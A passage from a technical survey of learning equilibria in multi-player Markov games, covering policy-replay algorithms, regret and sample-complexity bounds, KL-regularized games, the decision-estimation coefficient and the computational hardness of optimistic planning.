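Both papers handle outdated data with policy replay. The players keep their past policies and rerun them whenever they need data. The old policies return the players to states they have learned to reach, and the new data reflect how everyone currently acts at the step under study.

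The basic algorithm of Wang and colleagues is V-Learning with Policy Replay (VLPR). In iteration $t$ it builds a new joint policy $\pi^{t+1}$, starting from the last step and working backwards. At step $h$ it does the following:

1. The players draw one of the policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t$ at random and follow it for the first $h-1$ steps.
2. At step $h$, each player runs a no-regret algorithm over many such episodes, with $r_{i,h}+\overline V_{i,h+1}(s')$ as its payoff. The average of the policies they use becomes $\pi_h^{t+1}$.
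3. The players hold $\pi_h^{t+1}$ fixed and collect new data. Each player fits its own value by regression and adds a bonus to obtain $\overline V_{i,h}$.

The algorithm fixes $\overline V_{i,h+1}$ before learning at step $h$ begins. After that, only the players' policies at step $h$ can change, and no-regret algorithms are designed to cope with changing opponents. These policies also stay fixed during the regression.

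Let $G_{i,h}(s)$ bound what player $i$ could gain at state $s$ by deviating from $\pi_h^{t+1}$, when payoffs include $\overline V_{i,h+1}$. The bonus raises the estimate by between $G_{i,h}(s)$ and $2G_{i,h}(s)$, apart from clipping at the highest possible value. The estimate therefore covers every profitable deviation, and unrolling it gives

$$V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}^{t+1}}-V_i^{\pi^{t+1}}\;\le\;\overline V_{i,1}(s_1)-V_i^{\pi^{t+1}}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^{t+1}}\big[G_{i,h}(s_h)\big].$$

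As with a single learner, the bound depends only on bonuses along the path played, and replaying $\pi^{t+1}$ in later iterations reduces them.

The guarantee has to hold at every state because a new policy may visit states in very different proportions from the replayed policies. The linear version uses a follow-the-perturbed-leader method, which fits a single weight vector to past payoffs, adds random noise to it, and chooses the best action under the perturbed weights. Each draw of the noise gives a linear argmax policy, and the regret bound holds at all states simultaneously. A separate no-regret algorithm at each state would also achieve the guarantee, but the resulting policies could vary between states in ways the features cannot describe.

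### Fewer policy updates

VLPR needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. Iteration $t$ uses about $t$ episodes for each step and exploration policy, since the data must represent all $t$ past policies. The total number of episodes therefore grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$. For example, 10,000 iterations require about 50 million episodes for each step and exploration policy.

Most of these updates are unnecessary, because adding one policy to a collection of 5,000 hardly changes the states that the collection reaches. The accelerated version, AVLPR, updates the policy only after the accumulated information has grown substantially. The number of updates then grows like $\log T$ over $T$ iterations. With linear features, AVLPR finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE in about

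$$\frac{n^2d^4H^6A^5}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. With five actions per player, the factor $A^5$ is 3,125, and it stays the same when more players join. The fifth power is still high. It arises because the players choose actions uniformly at random at the step they are learning.

In the tabular case, AVLPR needs about $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, a factor of $HS$ more than V-learning. It outputs a Markov policy, whereas V-learning's policy generally depends on the history of the episode. SPoCMAR, an earlier algorithm for Markov CCEs, needed a number of episodes that scales as $1/\varepsilon^3$.

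### Estimating the payoff of every action

PReFI, the algorithm of Cui and colleagues, also replays policies, learns backwards from the last step, and adds bonuses to linear estimates, but it supplies payoffs to the no-regret algorithm differently. In self-play the other players are not really adversaries, so they can hold their policies fixed while player $i$ gathers a batch of data and uses it to estimate the payoffs of all its actions at once. This allows full-information no-regret algorithms, which are much easier to design than bandit algorithms that observe only the payoff of the chosen action.

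PReFI keeps a running measure of how much each new policy adds in directions of feature space that the replayed data cover poorly. It updates its collection of policies when this measure passes a threshold for any player at any step, which happens at most about $nHd$ times. It also keeps lower estimates of the players' values and returns the policy for which the largest gap between upper and lower estimates is smallest.

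The total is about $n^4H^{10}d^4\log A/\varepsilon^4$ episodes for a CCE, and $A$ times as many for a correlated equilibrium. The rate is $1/\varepsilon^4$ because the no-regret algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and each round needs its own batch of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

With ten players, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, AVLPR's bound is about 50,000 times smaller than PReFI's when each player has five actions, equal to it at about 52 actions, and about 20 times larger at 100. These comparisons ignore constants and the differences between the completeness assumptions. If the features fit the game only up to an error $\nu$, PReFI's guarantee weakens by $4\nu$.

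Cui and colleagues also identify games with many players in which a Nash equilibrium can be learned. In a Markov potential game, when one player deviates, that player's gain equals the increase in a potential function shared by all players. Congestion games have this property. In each round of the algorithm, every player learns a best response while the others keep their policies fixed, and the player with the largest gain switches to its best response. Each switch raises the potential by at least about $\varepsilon/4$, and the potential can rise by at most $nH$, so there are at most about $4nH/\varepsilon$ switches. With linear features, the algorithm takes about $n^2H^7d^4/\varepsilon^3$ episodes.

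### Removing the dependence on the number of actions

A single learner with linear features can reach the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate without polynomial dependence on the number of actions. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) achieves both for many players by refining the AVLPR framework.

The original analysis requires a fixed number that, with high probability, bounds how much any player could gain by deviating from a new policy. Proving such a bound for a more sample-efficient bandit algorithm would require solving an open problem about linear bandits, so Wang and colleagues use uniformly random actions instead. Dai and colleagues replace the fixed number with an estimate computed from the data. With high probability, this estimate is at least as large as the true gain, and its average is small.

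An estimate with a small average can still be large on a particular run, so the algorithm constructs several candidate policies and keeps the one with the smallest estimate. By Markov's inequality, each estimate is at most twice its average with probability at least 1/2. With ten independent attempts, the probability that all ten estimates exceed this level is less than one in a thousand.

The estimates are also less reliable for actions a player rarely chooses. If a player chooses an action with probability 1/1,000, correcting for its rarity multiplies the observed payoff by 1,000, so a single sample can be very misleading. Dai and colleagues therefore use bonuses that depend on the action as well as the state. These bonuses can be very large for rare actions but stay small on average because the player seldom chooses those actions.

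*RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan et al., 2024) obtains similar results when the players can restart the game from any state they have already visited. Its method keeps a small core set of states and actions that represents the rest well.

| Method | Data | Bound for a CCE |
|---|---|---|
| PReFI | Online play | $n^4H^{10}d^4\log A/\varepsilon^4$ |
| AVLPR | Online play | $n^2H^6d^4A^5/\varepsilon^2$ |
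| Refined AVLPR | Online play | Polynomial in $n$, $H$ and $d$, times $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Core-set method | Restarts from visited states | $n^2H^6d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

The bounds in the last two rows also contain a factor of $\log S$. Fan and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can reach the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate without this factor or a polynomial dependence on $A$.

### Mirror descent over policies

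AVLPR's bonuses require a form of optimistic closure, since the class must represent values computed from inflated estimates. DORIS, the algorithm of Zhan, Lee and Yang in *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent*, uses global optimism instead, so it can work with more general function classes. Like OP-EXP3, it draws each player's policy from a distribution $p_i^k$ over a class $\Pi_i$. After episode $k$, mirror descent raises the probability of policies $\mu$ with high optimistic estimates $\overline V_i^k(\mu)$ against the others' revealed policies:

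$$p_i^{k+1}(\mu)\;\propto\;p_i^k(\mu)\,e^{\eta\overline V_i^k(\mu)}.$$

If all the players run DORIS, the average of their joint play is an approximate CCE, by the same argument as for exponential weights in a one-step game. However, the functions in each player's value class take everyone else's actions as inputs. With ten players and five actions each, the other nine have almost two million joint actions, so the dimension in the regret bound can still grow exponentially with the number of players $n$.

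Decentralized Optimistic Policy Mirror Descent (DOPMD), by Wang and colleagues, removes this dependence by evaluating marginal Q-functions. In each round, every player draws a policy from its distribution. The players then take turns exploring. During player $i$'s turn, the others follow their drawn policies, so player $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can build a confidence set for its marginal Q-functions.

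Player $i$ must evaluate every policy in $\Pi_i$, because the mirror-descent update uses all the estimates. The player therefore explores with the policy whose highest and lowest surviving estimates are furthest apart. GOLF would choose the policy with the highest estimate, which could leave large errors in the estimates for policies that look poor.

Let $d_i$ be the Bellman-Eluder dimension of player $i$'s class when the others' policies are fixed. DOPMD needs about

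$$\frac{H^6\sum_id_i}{\varepsilon^4}\,\log^2\Big(\sum_i|\Pi_i||\mathcal F_i|\Big)$$

episodes. The rate is $1/\varepsilon^4$ because each of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of exploration.

DOPMD can handle games that AVLPR probably cannot, such as linear quadratic games. In these games, the next state is a linear function of the state and actions plus noise, and rewards are quadratic. If the players use linear policies, each player's value function is quadratic, so a class of quadratic functions is complete. Adding a bonus generally makes the estimate non-quadratic, but DOPMD adds no bonuses to the value functions.

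### A weaker kind of equilibrium

DOPMD finds a policy-class-restricted CCE, in which no player can gain by switching to another policy in its class $\Pi_i$. DORIS has the same limitation. The restriction can matter even if each $\Pi_i$ contains every Markov policy.

Suppose that in a ten-step game, player 1 earns 1 at each step where its coin matches player 2's, and player 2 always earns 0. At the start of the episode, player 2 chooses at random between always showing heads and always showing tails. Player 1 tosses a fair coin at every step and earns 5 on average. No Markov policy does better, because player 2 is equally likely to show either side at any given step. But a player with memory can copy player 2's first coin from the second step on, which earns 9.5 on average. The joint policy is therefore a CCE when deviations are restricted to Markov policies, even though player 1 could gain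 4.5 by using memory.

For any $H>2$, Wang and colleagues construct a game in which the restricted gap is zero and the true gap is at least $H/4$. The two gaps can differ whenever the players draw whole policies at the start, because early actions then reveal what the others will do later. AVLPR's output avoids this problem by redrawing the shared randomness at every step.

### Robust games with many players

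*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) applies per-player linear features to games whose true transitions may differ from those in training. The earlier linear method for robust games, DR-CCE-LSI, uses features of the joint action, so its feature dimension in the tabular case is $S\prod_iA_i$. Gai and Shi first average the transitions over the other players' actions, then allow each player's averaged next-state distribution to shift by up to $\sigma_i$ in total variation.

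For each player, the algorithm selects at most $d(d+1)/2$ pairs of a state and one of that player's actions, and samples them with a simulator. These samples are enough to estimate the linear model everywhere, even if there are infinitely many states. The algorithm finds a robust CCE with about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples.

Without a simulator, players who see only the training environment cannot in general achieve sublinear regret. This holds even for a single learner, a result Gai and Shi credit to Lu and colleagues (2024). Zheng and Lin obtain sublinear regret by adding conditions on the game, whereas Gai and Shi let the players also sample from an adversarial environment. Given a value function, this environment draws next states from the worst distribution within the allowed shift. Robotics and driving researchers similarly train systems under deliberately difficult conditions.

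The players do not know the true robust value function, so they give the adversarial environment pessimistic estimates of it. To learn about step $h$, they spend the first $h-1$ steps in this environment, which leads them to the states that matter in the worst case. They then take step $h$ in the training environment, whose transitions are linear in the features, and use that step for regression. The players update their policies using optimistic estimates.

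Over $T$ rounds the regret is at most of order $H^2dA\sqrt T$. But each round has $T$ inner iterations, and in each of these the algorithm collects about $T$ trajectories for every player and step, or about $nHT^3$ trajectories over all rounds. The regret does not count the losses incurred while collecting them. Reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^4d^2A^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so the number of trajectories grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$, and halving the error takes 64 times as many.

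The linearity assumption is also restrictive because Gai and Shi state it for every joint policy. The other players can then affect a given player's rewards or transitions in at most $d$ states at each step, by the argument that shows such games are essentially tabular. In all other states, of which there may be infinitely many, that player is in effect playing alone.

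## How close the regret bounds are to the best possible

The papers behind these algorithms use different reward scales, count time differently and measure regret against different benchmarks, so a smaller bound does not always mean a better guarantee. The table below puts the main bounds on one scale, where each step's reward is at most $1/H$ and an episode's total is at most 1. It includes Nash-UCRL, an algorithm not discussed earlier in this report. Chen, Zhou and Gu designed it for two-player games whose transition kernel is a linear mixture with $d$ unknown weights (*Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games*, 2021).

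| Algorithm | Game and function class | What the learner controls or sees | Type of regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI | Two players, tabular | Controls both players | Exploitability of both | $\sqrt{HSABK}$ |
| OMNI-VI | Two players, linear rewards and kernel | Controls both players | Exploitability of both | $H\sqrt{d^3K}$ |
| Nash-UCRL | Two players, linear mixture | Controls both players | Exploitability of both | $d\sqrt{HK}$ |
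| GOLF with Exploiter | Two players, complete value class | Controls both players | Exploitability of the max-player | $H\sqrt{dK\beta}$ |
| ONEMG | Two players, value class complete for the Nash operator | Sees the opponent's actions | Value | $H\sqrt{dK\log\mathcal N}$ |
| OP-EXP3 | Two players, tabular | Sees actions, then the opponent's policy | External | $HS\sqrt{ABK}$ |
| V-OL | Two players, tabular | Sees only its own actions | Value | $H(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ |
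| Weighted value tables | Two players, tabular | Sees only its own actions | Empirical Nash-value | $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ |
| VMG | $n$ players, linear mixture | Controls all players | Average gain from deviating | $d\sqrt{HK}$ |
| MAMEX | $n$ players, complete value classes | Controls all players | Total gain from deviating | $nH(d+\Upsilon)\sqrt K$ |

Every row assumes realizability. The bounds omit constants, logarithmic factors and terms that matter only in short runs. $S$ is the number of states at a single step, and $A$ and $B$ are the two players' action counts. $\beta$, $\log\mathcal N$ and $\Upsilon$ are each roughly the logarithm of the class size, and $\Upsilon$ also includes the logarithm of the number of joint policies.

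Most of the conversions divide the regret bound by $H$. If an algorithm's theorem allows a reward of 1 at every step, dividing the rewards by $H$ also divides the regret by $H$. The bounds for GOLF with Exploiter, ONEMG and MAMEX apply directly to games with a total reward of at most 1. For MAMEX, the table replaces the decoupling coefficient with its upper bound of about $dH$.

Chen, Zhou and Gu state their bound as $dH\sqrt T$, where $T=KH$ counts steps instead of episodes. In terms of episodes, the bound is $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$, and dividing by $H$ gives $d\sqrt{HK}$. In the paper behind the weighted value tables, $S$ counts the states of all steps together, so it is $H$ times the $S$ used here. In the VMG row, $K$ counts rounds of $n+1$ episodes, and the regret leaves out the $n$ episodes in each round in which a player deviates.

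The methods with one function class per player have sample complexity bounds but no regret bounds, so they are not in the table. On the table's scale, AVLPR's bound becomes $n^2H^4d^4A^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and the factor $H^6/\varepsilon^4$ in DOPMD's bound becomes $H^2/\varepsilon^4$. AVLPR's bound is often better than MAMEX's, even though it grows with $n^2$ rather than $n$, because MAMEX's $d$ is for a class of joint-action functions and can grow exponentially with $n$.

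### Reading one bound

Take GOLF with Exploiter in a game with 10 steps, a dimension of 20 and a class whose size has a logarithm of 100. To make the max-player's policy 0.1-optimal, the bound asks for

$$\frac{H^2d\log(\text{size})}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{100\times20\times100}{0.01}=20\text{ million episodes}$$

before constants. A second run for the min-player doubles this, and an accuracy of 0.01 takes 100 times as many. For the first 200,000 episodes the bound says nothing at all, since it allows an average loss above 1 and no policy can lose more than that.

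Nash-VI, a tabular algorithm, needs $HSAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This reaches 20 million when $SAB=20{,}000$, as with 200 states at each step and ten actions per player. In smaller games, Nash-VI has the better guarantee.

### Lower bounds

The $\sqrt K$ in most rows comes from the difficulty of telling similar options apart. Suppose the max-player can toss one of two coins whose winning probabilities differ by $\Delta$. Finding the better coin takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tosses. If $\Delta$ is about $1/\sqrt K$, then $K$ episodes are barely enough, so any learner picks the worse coin in a constant fraction of them and loses about $\sqrt K$ in total.

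A tabular game can contain about $HSA$ such coins, where only one is tossed per episode and its outcome determines the rewards for the rest of the episode. Each coin is then tossed about $K/(HSA)$ times. The learner can fail to detect a margin as large as $\sqrt{HSA/K}$, so the total loss rises to order $\sqrt{HSAK}$. If the max-player's action matters in half the states and the min-player's in the other half, both players face this problem. The corresponding lower bound on the number of episodes has order $HS(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ on the table's scale.

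Nash-VI has the right dependence on $H$, but its bound grows with the number of joint actions, $AB$. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, were the first to replace this product with a sum, using an early form of V-learning. V-learning needs about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes on the table's scale, where $A$ is now the larger of the two action counts. This has the right dependence on the actions but is a factor of $H^2$ above the lower bound. With equal action counts, V-learning has a smaller bound than Nash-VI once each player has more than about $H^2$ actions, which is 100 actions in a ten-step game. With a simulator, Q-FTRL avoids both the product of the action counts and the extra factor of $H^2$, so the remaining gap concerns exploration.

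The clearest example of a near-optimal bound is for linear mixture games, where Chen, Zhou and Gu prove a lower bound of order $dH\sqrt T$ that matches Nash-UCRL's upper bound up to logarithmic factors. VMG's regret bound has the same dependence on $d$, $H$ and $K$.

The bound for hidden actions is further from optimal. A single-learner problem is a game in which the opponent has only one action, so the single-learner lower bound of order $\sqrt{HSAK}$ also applies here. The upper bound of Liu, Luo and colleagues matches it in $K$ and $A$ but is larger by a factor of $H\sqrt S$. With 10 steps and 100 states per step, this factor is 100, so the upper bound requires 10,000 times as many episodes as the lower bound for the same average regret.

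No lower bound of the form $H\sqrt{dK\beta}$ holds for every function class, and the tabular case shows how loose the upper bound can be. A tabular class has a dimension and a log-size of about $SAB$ each, so the general bound becomes $H\,SAB\sqrt K$, which is larger than Nash-VI's bound by a factor of $\sqrt{HSAB}$. With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions per player, that factor is about 316 in regret, or 100,000 in the number of episodes.

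The general bound is so much larger partly because the function class increases it twice, once through $d$ and once through $\beta$. Nash-VI largely avoids the second increase by using $V^\star$ as a fixed comparison. Its variance-based bonus reduces the bound further, whereas the general argument bounds each step separately. Chen, Chi and colleagues write that even for single learners, sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings.

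### When regret can grow more slowly than √K

The coin argument works only if the margin shrinks as $K$ grows. In a fixed problem where one coin is better by 0.1, a single learner has to toss the worse coin only about $100\log K$ times, so it loses about $10\log K$ in total.

A fixed margin does not help in the same way when the equilibrium is mixed. In matching pennies, a max-player who shows heads with probability $\tfrac12+x$ guarantees an expected payoff of only $\tfrac12-|x|$. If the payoffs are noisy, a learner that estimates them from $k$ episodes and plays the resulting equilibrium gets the probability wrong by about $1/\sqrt k$ and loses about that much in the worst case. Over $K$ episodes, these losses add up to order $\sqrt K$.

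A penalty for departing from a reference policy changes this calculation. Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, study games with the objective

$$\mathbb E_{\mu,\nu}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[r_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)-\tau\log\frac{\mu_h(a_h\mid s_h)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref},h}(a_h\mid s_h)}+\tau\log\frac{\nu_h(b_h\mid s_h)}{\nu_{\mathrm{ref},h}(b_h\mid s_h)}\Big].$$

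The reference policies $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\nu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are fixed in advance, and $\tau>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of each logarithm is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when a policy equals its reference and grows as the two move apart. The max-player maximises the whole expression and the min-player minimises it, so a penalty on one player benefits the other. The uses Nayak and colleagues intended include training language models by self-play, where the reference policy is the pretrained model.

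With uniform reference policies and $\tau=0.1$, the equilibrium of matching pennies is still a fair coin, but small mistakes do much less harm. An error of $x=0.02$ reduces the max-player's guaranteed objective by about 0.002, compared with 0.02 without regularization. Halving the error to 0.01 cuts the loss to a quarter, about 0.0005. The loss shrinks this quickly because the opponent is now penalized for switching entirely to tails and gains less from shifting toward tails when the max-player's mistake is smaller.

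The general reason is that the best response to a fixed opponent now has a smooth formula,

$$\mu_h^\dagger(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu_{\mathrm{ref},h}(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu_h(s)}\big[Q_h(s,a,b)\big]\Big),$$

where $Q_h$ includes future penalties. For games with one step, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, show that playing $\mu$ instead of $\mu^\dagger$ costs exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu^\dagger)$. If $\mu$ is the best response under payoff estimates that are wrong by at most $e$, this divergence is at most $e^2/(2\tau^2)$, so the loss is at most

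$$\frac{e^2}{2\tau}.$$

Estimation errors still shrink like $1/\sqrt k$, but the losses now shrink like $1/k$. Over a million episodes, the sum of $1/\sqrt k$ is about 2,000 and the sum of $1/k$ is about 14. In a linear game, the same change replaces a sum of bonuses with a sum of squared bonuses. The ellipsoid argument bounds the sum of squares directly by a multiple of $d\log K$. Zhang and colleagues use the same smoothness to learn from a fixed dataset of $n$ samples with an error of order $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

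### Optimism in KL-regularised games

The equilibrium policies themselves have no such formula, since each depends on the other. SOMG, the algorithm of Nayak and colleagues for Markov games, therefore uses best responses. It fits plain, upper and lower estimates of the Q-function and takes the equilibrium $(\mu^k,\nu^k)$ of the plain estimate. It then computes two optimistic best responses, the max-player's to $\nu^k$ under the upper estimate and the min-player's to $\mu^k$ under the lower estimate. In each round the players run two episodes, each pairing one best response with the equilibrium policy it responds to. The regret counts only $(\mu^k,\nu^k)$.

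Nayak and colleagues use larger bonuses than usual, an approach they call superoptimism. The upper estimate must exceed the true value, as usual, but it must also exceed the plain estimate by at least as much as the plain estimate exceeds the true value. The learner can then use the gap between the two estimates to measure the plain estimate's error. Ordinary bonuses already have this property in one-step games.

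If rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ features, the combined regret of the two players over $K$ rounds is at most of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{d^3H^5}{\tau}\log^2K,\;\;H^2\sqrt{d^3K}\Big\}$$

on the table's scale, leaving out the other logarithmic factors. (Shrinking the rewards by a factor of $H$ shrinks $\tau$ too, so the published $H^7$ becomes $H^5$.) The second term exceeds OMNI-VI's bound by a factor of $H$, because the opponent's penalties can push a player's value to about $H$ times the largest total reward. If the min-player has only one action, the penalties disappear and the logarithmic bound improves by a factor of $H^2$. It then matches the single-learner result of Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

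The logarithmic term becomes the smaller one only after a very large number of rounds. With $d=20$, $H=10$ and $\tau=0.01$, the two terms cross after about 80 trillion rounds, even ignoring the logarithms. In a one-step game the corresponding bounds are $d^2\log^2K/\tau$ and $d\sqrt K$. For $d=20$ and $\tau=0.1$, these cross after about 40,000 rounds without the factor $\log^2K$ and about 10 billion with it.

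The dependence on the dimension also seems improvable. For a single learner with one state and $A$ actions, Ji, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of order $A\log^2K/\tau$ in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. The linear bound grows as $A^2$ for the same problem, since each action needs its own feature.

The faster rate is consistent with the $\sqrt K$ lower bounds because the penalty changes which equilibrium is learned. With uniform reference policies, the penalised equilibrium can have a combined exploitability of up to $\tau H(\log A+\log B)$ in the original game. Finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the original game therefore requires $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon/H$. The fast bound of $d^3H^5/(\tau\varepsilon)$ rounds then becomes $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$, which has the usual dependence on $\varepsilon$ and is worse than the ordinary bound by a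 factor of $H^2$. The faster rate is an improvement only when staying close to the reference policy is itself a goal.

SOMG adds bonuses at every state and joint action. Nayak and colleagues outline an extension to general function classes, but it requires the class to contain the value functions that SOMG computes from its inflated estimates. This is a form of optimistic closure, which methods based on global optimism do not need.

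### Where optimism wastes episodes

All the lower bounds so far apply to any algorithm. Optimism can also be wasteful in problems that another algorithm would find easy.

Suppose a learner has 1,024 actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. It also has ten actions that it knows give 0, but each reveals one binary digit of the good action's index. A learner that tries all ten learns the index after ten episodes, with a total regret of 10. An optimistic learner never tries them, because under every hypothesis still consistent with its data, one of the 1,024 actions gives a reward of 1. It therefore always picks one of those, and fails about 511 times on average before it succeeds. With 20 digits, the first learner has 20 failures and the optimistic learner has about half a million.

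Posterior sampling has the same flaw, because it plays the best action under whichever candidate it draws, and a revealing action is not best under any candidate. An optimistic exploiter can have this flaw too. If only one of 1,024 replies damages the max-player's policy, the exploiter tries the replies one by one and skips any that would only reveal which reply does the damage.

The Eluder dimension of the rewards is about 1,024 here, but ten episodes are enough to learn. So although a small Eluder dimension is sufficient for efficient learning, it isn't necessary. To find out what is necessary, we need a measure that accounts for information as well as reward.

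### The decision-estimation coefficient

Dylan Foster and coauthors introduced such a measure for single learners in 2021. Imagine that the learner has an estimate $\widehat M$ of the true model and must choose a distribution $p$ over policies. An adversary then picks the true model $M$ from the class $\mathcal M$. The learner pays its expected shortfall under $M$, but gets a refund if its policies would produce observations that distinguish $M$ from $\widehat M$. The decision-estimation coefficient is the net cost when both sides play well and the estimate is as unhelpful as possible:

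$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M)=\sup_{\widehat M}\,\min_p\,\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Big[V_M^\star-V_M^{\pi}-\gamma\,D^2\big(M(\pi),\widehat M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M(\pi)$ is the distribution of everything the learner observes when it plays $\pi$ in model $M$, $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to information relative to regret.

In the example, let $\widehat M$ assign equal probability to all 1,024 indices. A revealing action incurs a regret of 1 and shows a definite digit where $\widehat M$ predicted a fair coin, a squared distance of 0.29. The refund, which is $\gamma$ times this distance, offsets the regret once $\gamma$ reaches about 3.4. A random guess among the 1,024 actions incurs almost as much regret, but it nearly always produces the 0 that $\widehat M$ predicted, so its refund offsets the regret only once $\gamma$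 reaches about 700. A learner that minimises regret minus refund therefore chooses a revealing action first.

Rearranging the definition gives a regret bound. If the learner plays the minimising $p$ in every episode, its expected regret is at most

$$K\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M)+\gamma\cdot(\text{total squared error of its estimates}),$$

and for a finite class some estimators keep the total error to about $\log|\mathcal M|$. If the coefficient is at most $D/\gamma$ for some constant $D$, the best price gives regret of order $\sqrt{DK\log|\mathcal M|}$. The 2021 paper also proved a lower bound on regret in terms of the coefficient, and later work by Foster and coauthors sharpened these bounds. For a single learner, a small coefficient is therefore both sufficient and necessary for learning from few samples.

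Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, extend the coefficient to games. One algorithm controls all $n$ players for $K$ episodes and then outputs a joint policy $\pi$. The players' losses while exploring do not count. The shortfall of a single learner gives way to the total gain from deviating,

$$g_M(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[V_{i,M}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}-V_{i,M}^{\pi}\Big],$$

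which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. With suitable sets of policies and deviations, the framework covers Nash equilibria, CCEs and CEs, in matrix games as well as in Markov games with function approximation.

Foster and colleagues prove that the multi-agent coefficient gives both an upper and a lower bound on the number of samples needed, but these bounds are further apart than for a single learner. They also prove that no reasonable complexity measure can close the extra gaps.

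A second theorem helps explain the difference. Finding equilibria is statistically equivalent to a single-learner problem in which the learner never observes its reward. In an ordinary problem, a single learner can estimate a policy's value directly from the rewards it observes. Players who follow a joint policy observe the rewards from that policy, but not what they would have received by deviating. In the earlier game where both players repeated (top, left), every observation agreed with their estimate, and they never observed the gain from switching to bottom. If we treat the players as one learner choosing joint policies, its reward is $-g_M(\pi)$, which it has to infer from other observations.

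In some games this indirectness does little harm. Foster and colleagues give general conditions under which the multi-agent problem reduces to single-learner ones, and others under which the number of samples does not grow exponentially with the number of players. Their lower bounds hold even for an algorithm that coordinates all the players, so they also apply to players who learn separately. They leave for future work whether separate learners need more samples than a central one.

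## Computation and experiments

The bounds so far count episodes but don't measure the computation a learner does between them. In the earlier example, GOLF with Exploiter had a bound of 20 million episodes for a class whose size has a natural logarithm of 100. Such a class contains about $10^{43}$ candidates, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than $10^{26}$ years to go through them once. *The Power of Exploiter* describes its algorithm as sample-efficient but not computationally efficient. In 2021 it called the design of computationally efficient algorithms for general classes an open problem even for a single learner.

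### What each algorithm has to solve

| Algorithm | Problem to solve before each episode or round | When this is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | A general-sum Nash equilibrium at every state | No efficient method known, even for tables |
| Nash-VI, OMNI-VI | A CCE at every state the algorithm evaluates | Tables and linear kernels |
| GOLF with Exploiter | The best and worst candidates in two confidence sets, with matrix games inside | No efficient method known for general classes |
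| Posterior sampling | Two draws from reweighted posteriors | No efficient method known for general classes |
| MEX-MG | Two penalised fits, the first with a zero-sum Markov game inside | Gradient methods apply, without a guarantee |
| MAMEX | A penalised fit for every player and pure joint policy, then an equilibrium | Only with few joint policies |
| VMG | An equilibrium of the current model, a penalised fit, then one best response per player | Gradient methods apply to the fit, without a guarantee |

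Even the efficient methods can require a lot of computation. In every episode, OMNI-VI recomputes the value of each next state in its data, and computing each value requires solving a linear program. Over 10,000 episodes of ten steps each, it solves about 500 million linear programs.

In a confidence-set method, the learner can easily check one candidate by computing its loss, fitting the best competitor by regression and solving a matrix game at the initial state. Finding the best candidate is hard because the set of candidates that pass the test is generally not convex, even when they are linear in their weights. This is because the regression targets contain the candidate's own max-min values and the test subtracts the loss of the best fit. A local search can therefore stop at a candidate far from the best.

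MEX removes the constraint, so the learner can train a neural network on a single objective. But in MEX-MG, every change to the network also changes the Markov game whose value appears in that objective. Yang and colleagues cite this nested problem as one reason for designing VMG, which avoids it. VMG still requires planning in its model, and exact backward induction solves a game at every state, even though VMG's regret bound depends on the number of states only through $\log S$.

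### Optimistic planning with one learner

Optimism can make an easy planning problem hard even without an opponent. Suppose there is one state and one step, and a single learner chooses a vector $a$ of $d$ numbers between $-1$ and 1. The expected reward is $a^\top\theta$. If $\theta$ were known, the learner would set each entry of $a$ to 1 or $-1$ to match the sign of the corresponding entry of $\theta$.

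Now suppose $\theta$ is unknown and every reward so far has been 0. The least-squares estimate is then 0, and the confidence set is an ellipsoid $\theta^\top\Lambda\theta\le\beta$, where $\Lambda$ summarises the past actions. The optimistic value is

$$\max_a\;\max_{\theta^\top\Lambda\theta\le\beta}a^\top\theta=\sqrt\beta\;\max_a\sqrt{a^\top\Lambda^{-1}a}.$$

The maximum lies at one of the $2^d$ corners of the cube of actions. Suitable past actions can produce any positive definite matrix $\Lambda$, up to scale. The problem therefore includes maximum cut, which asks for a split of a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Maximum cut is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method solves the optimistic problem exactly unless P = NP.

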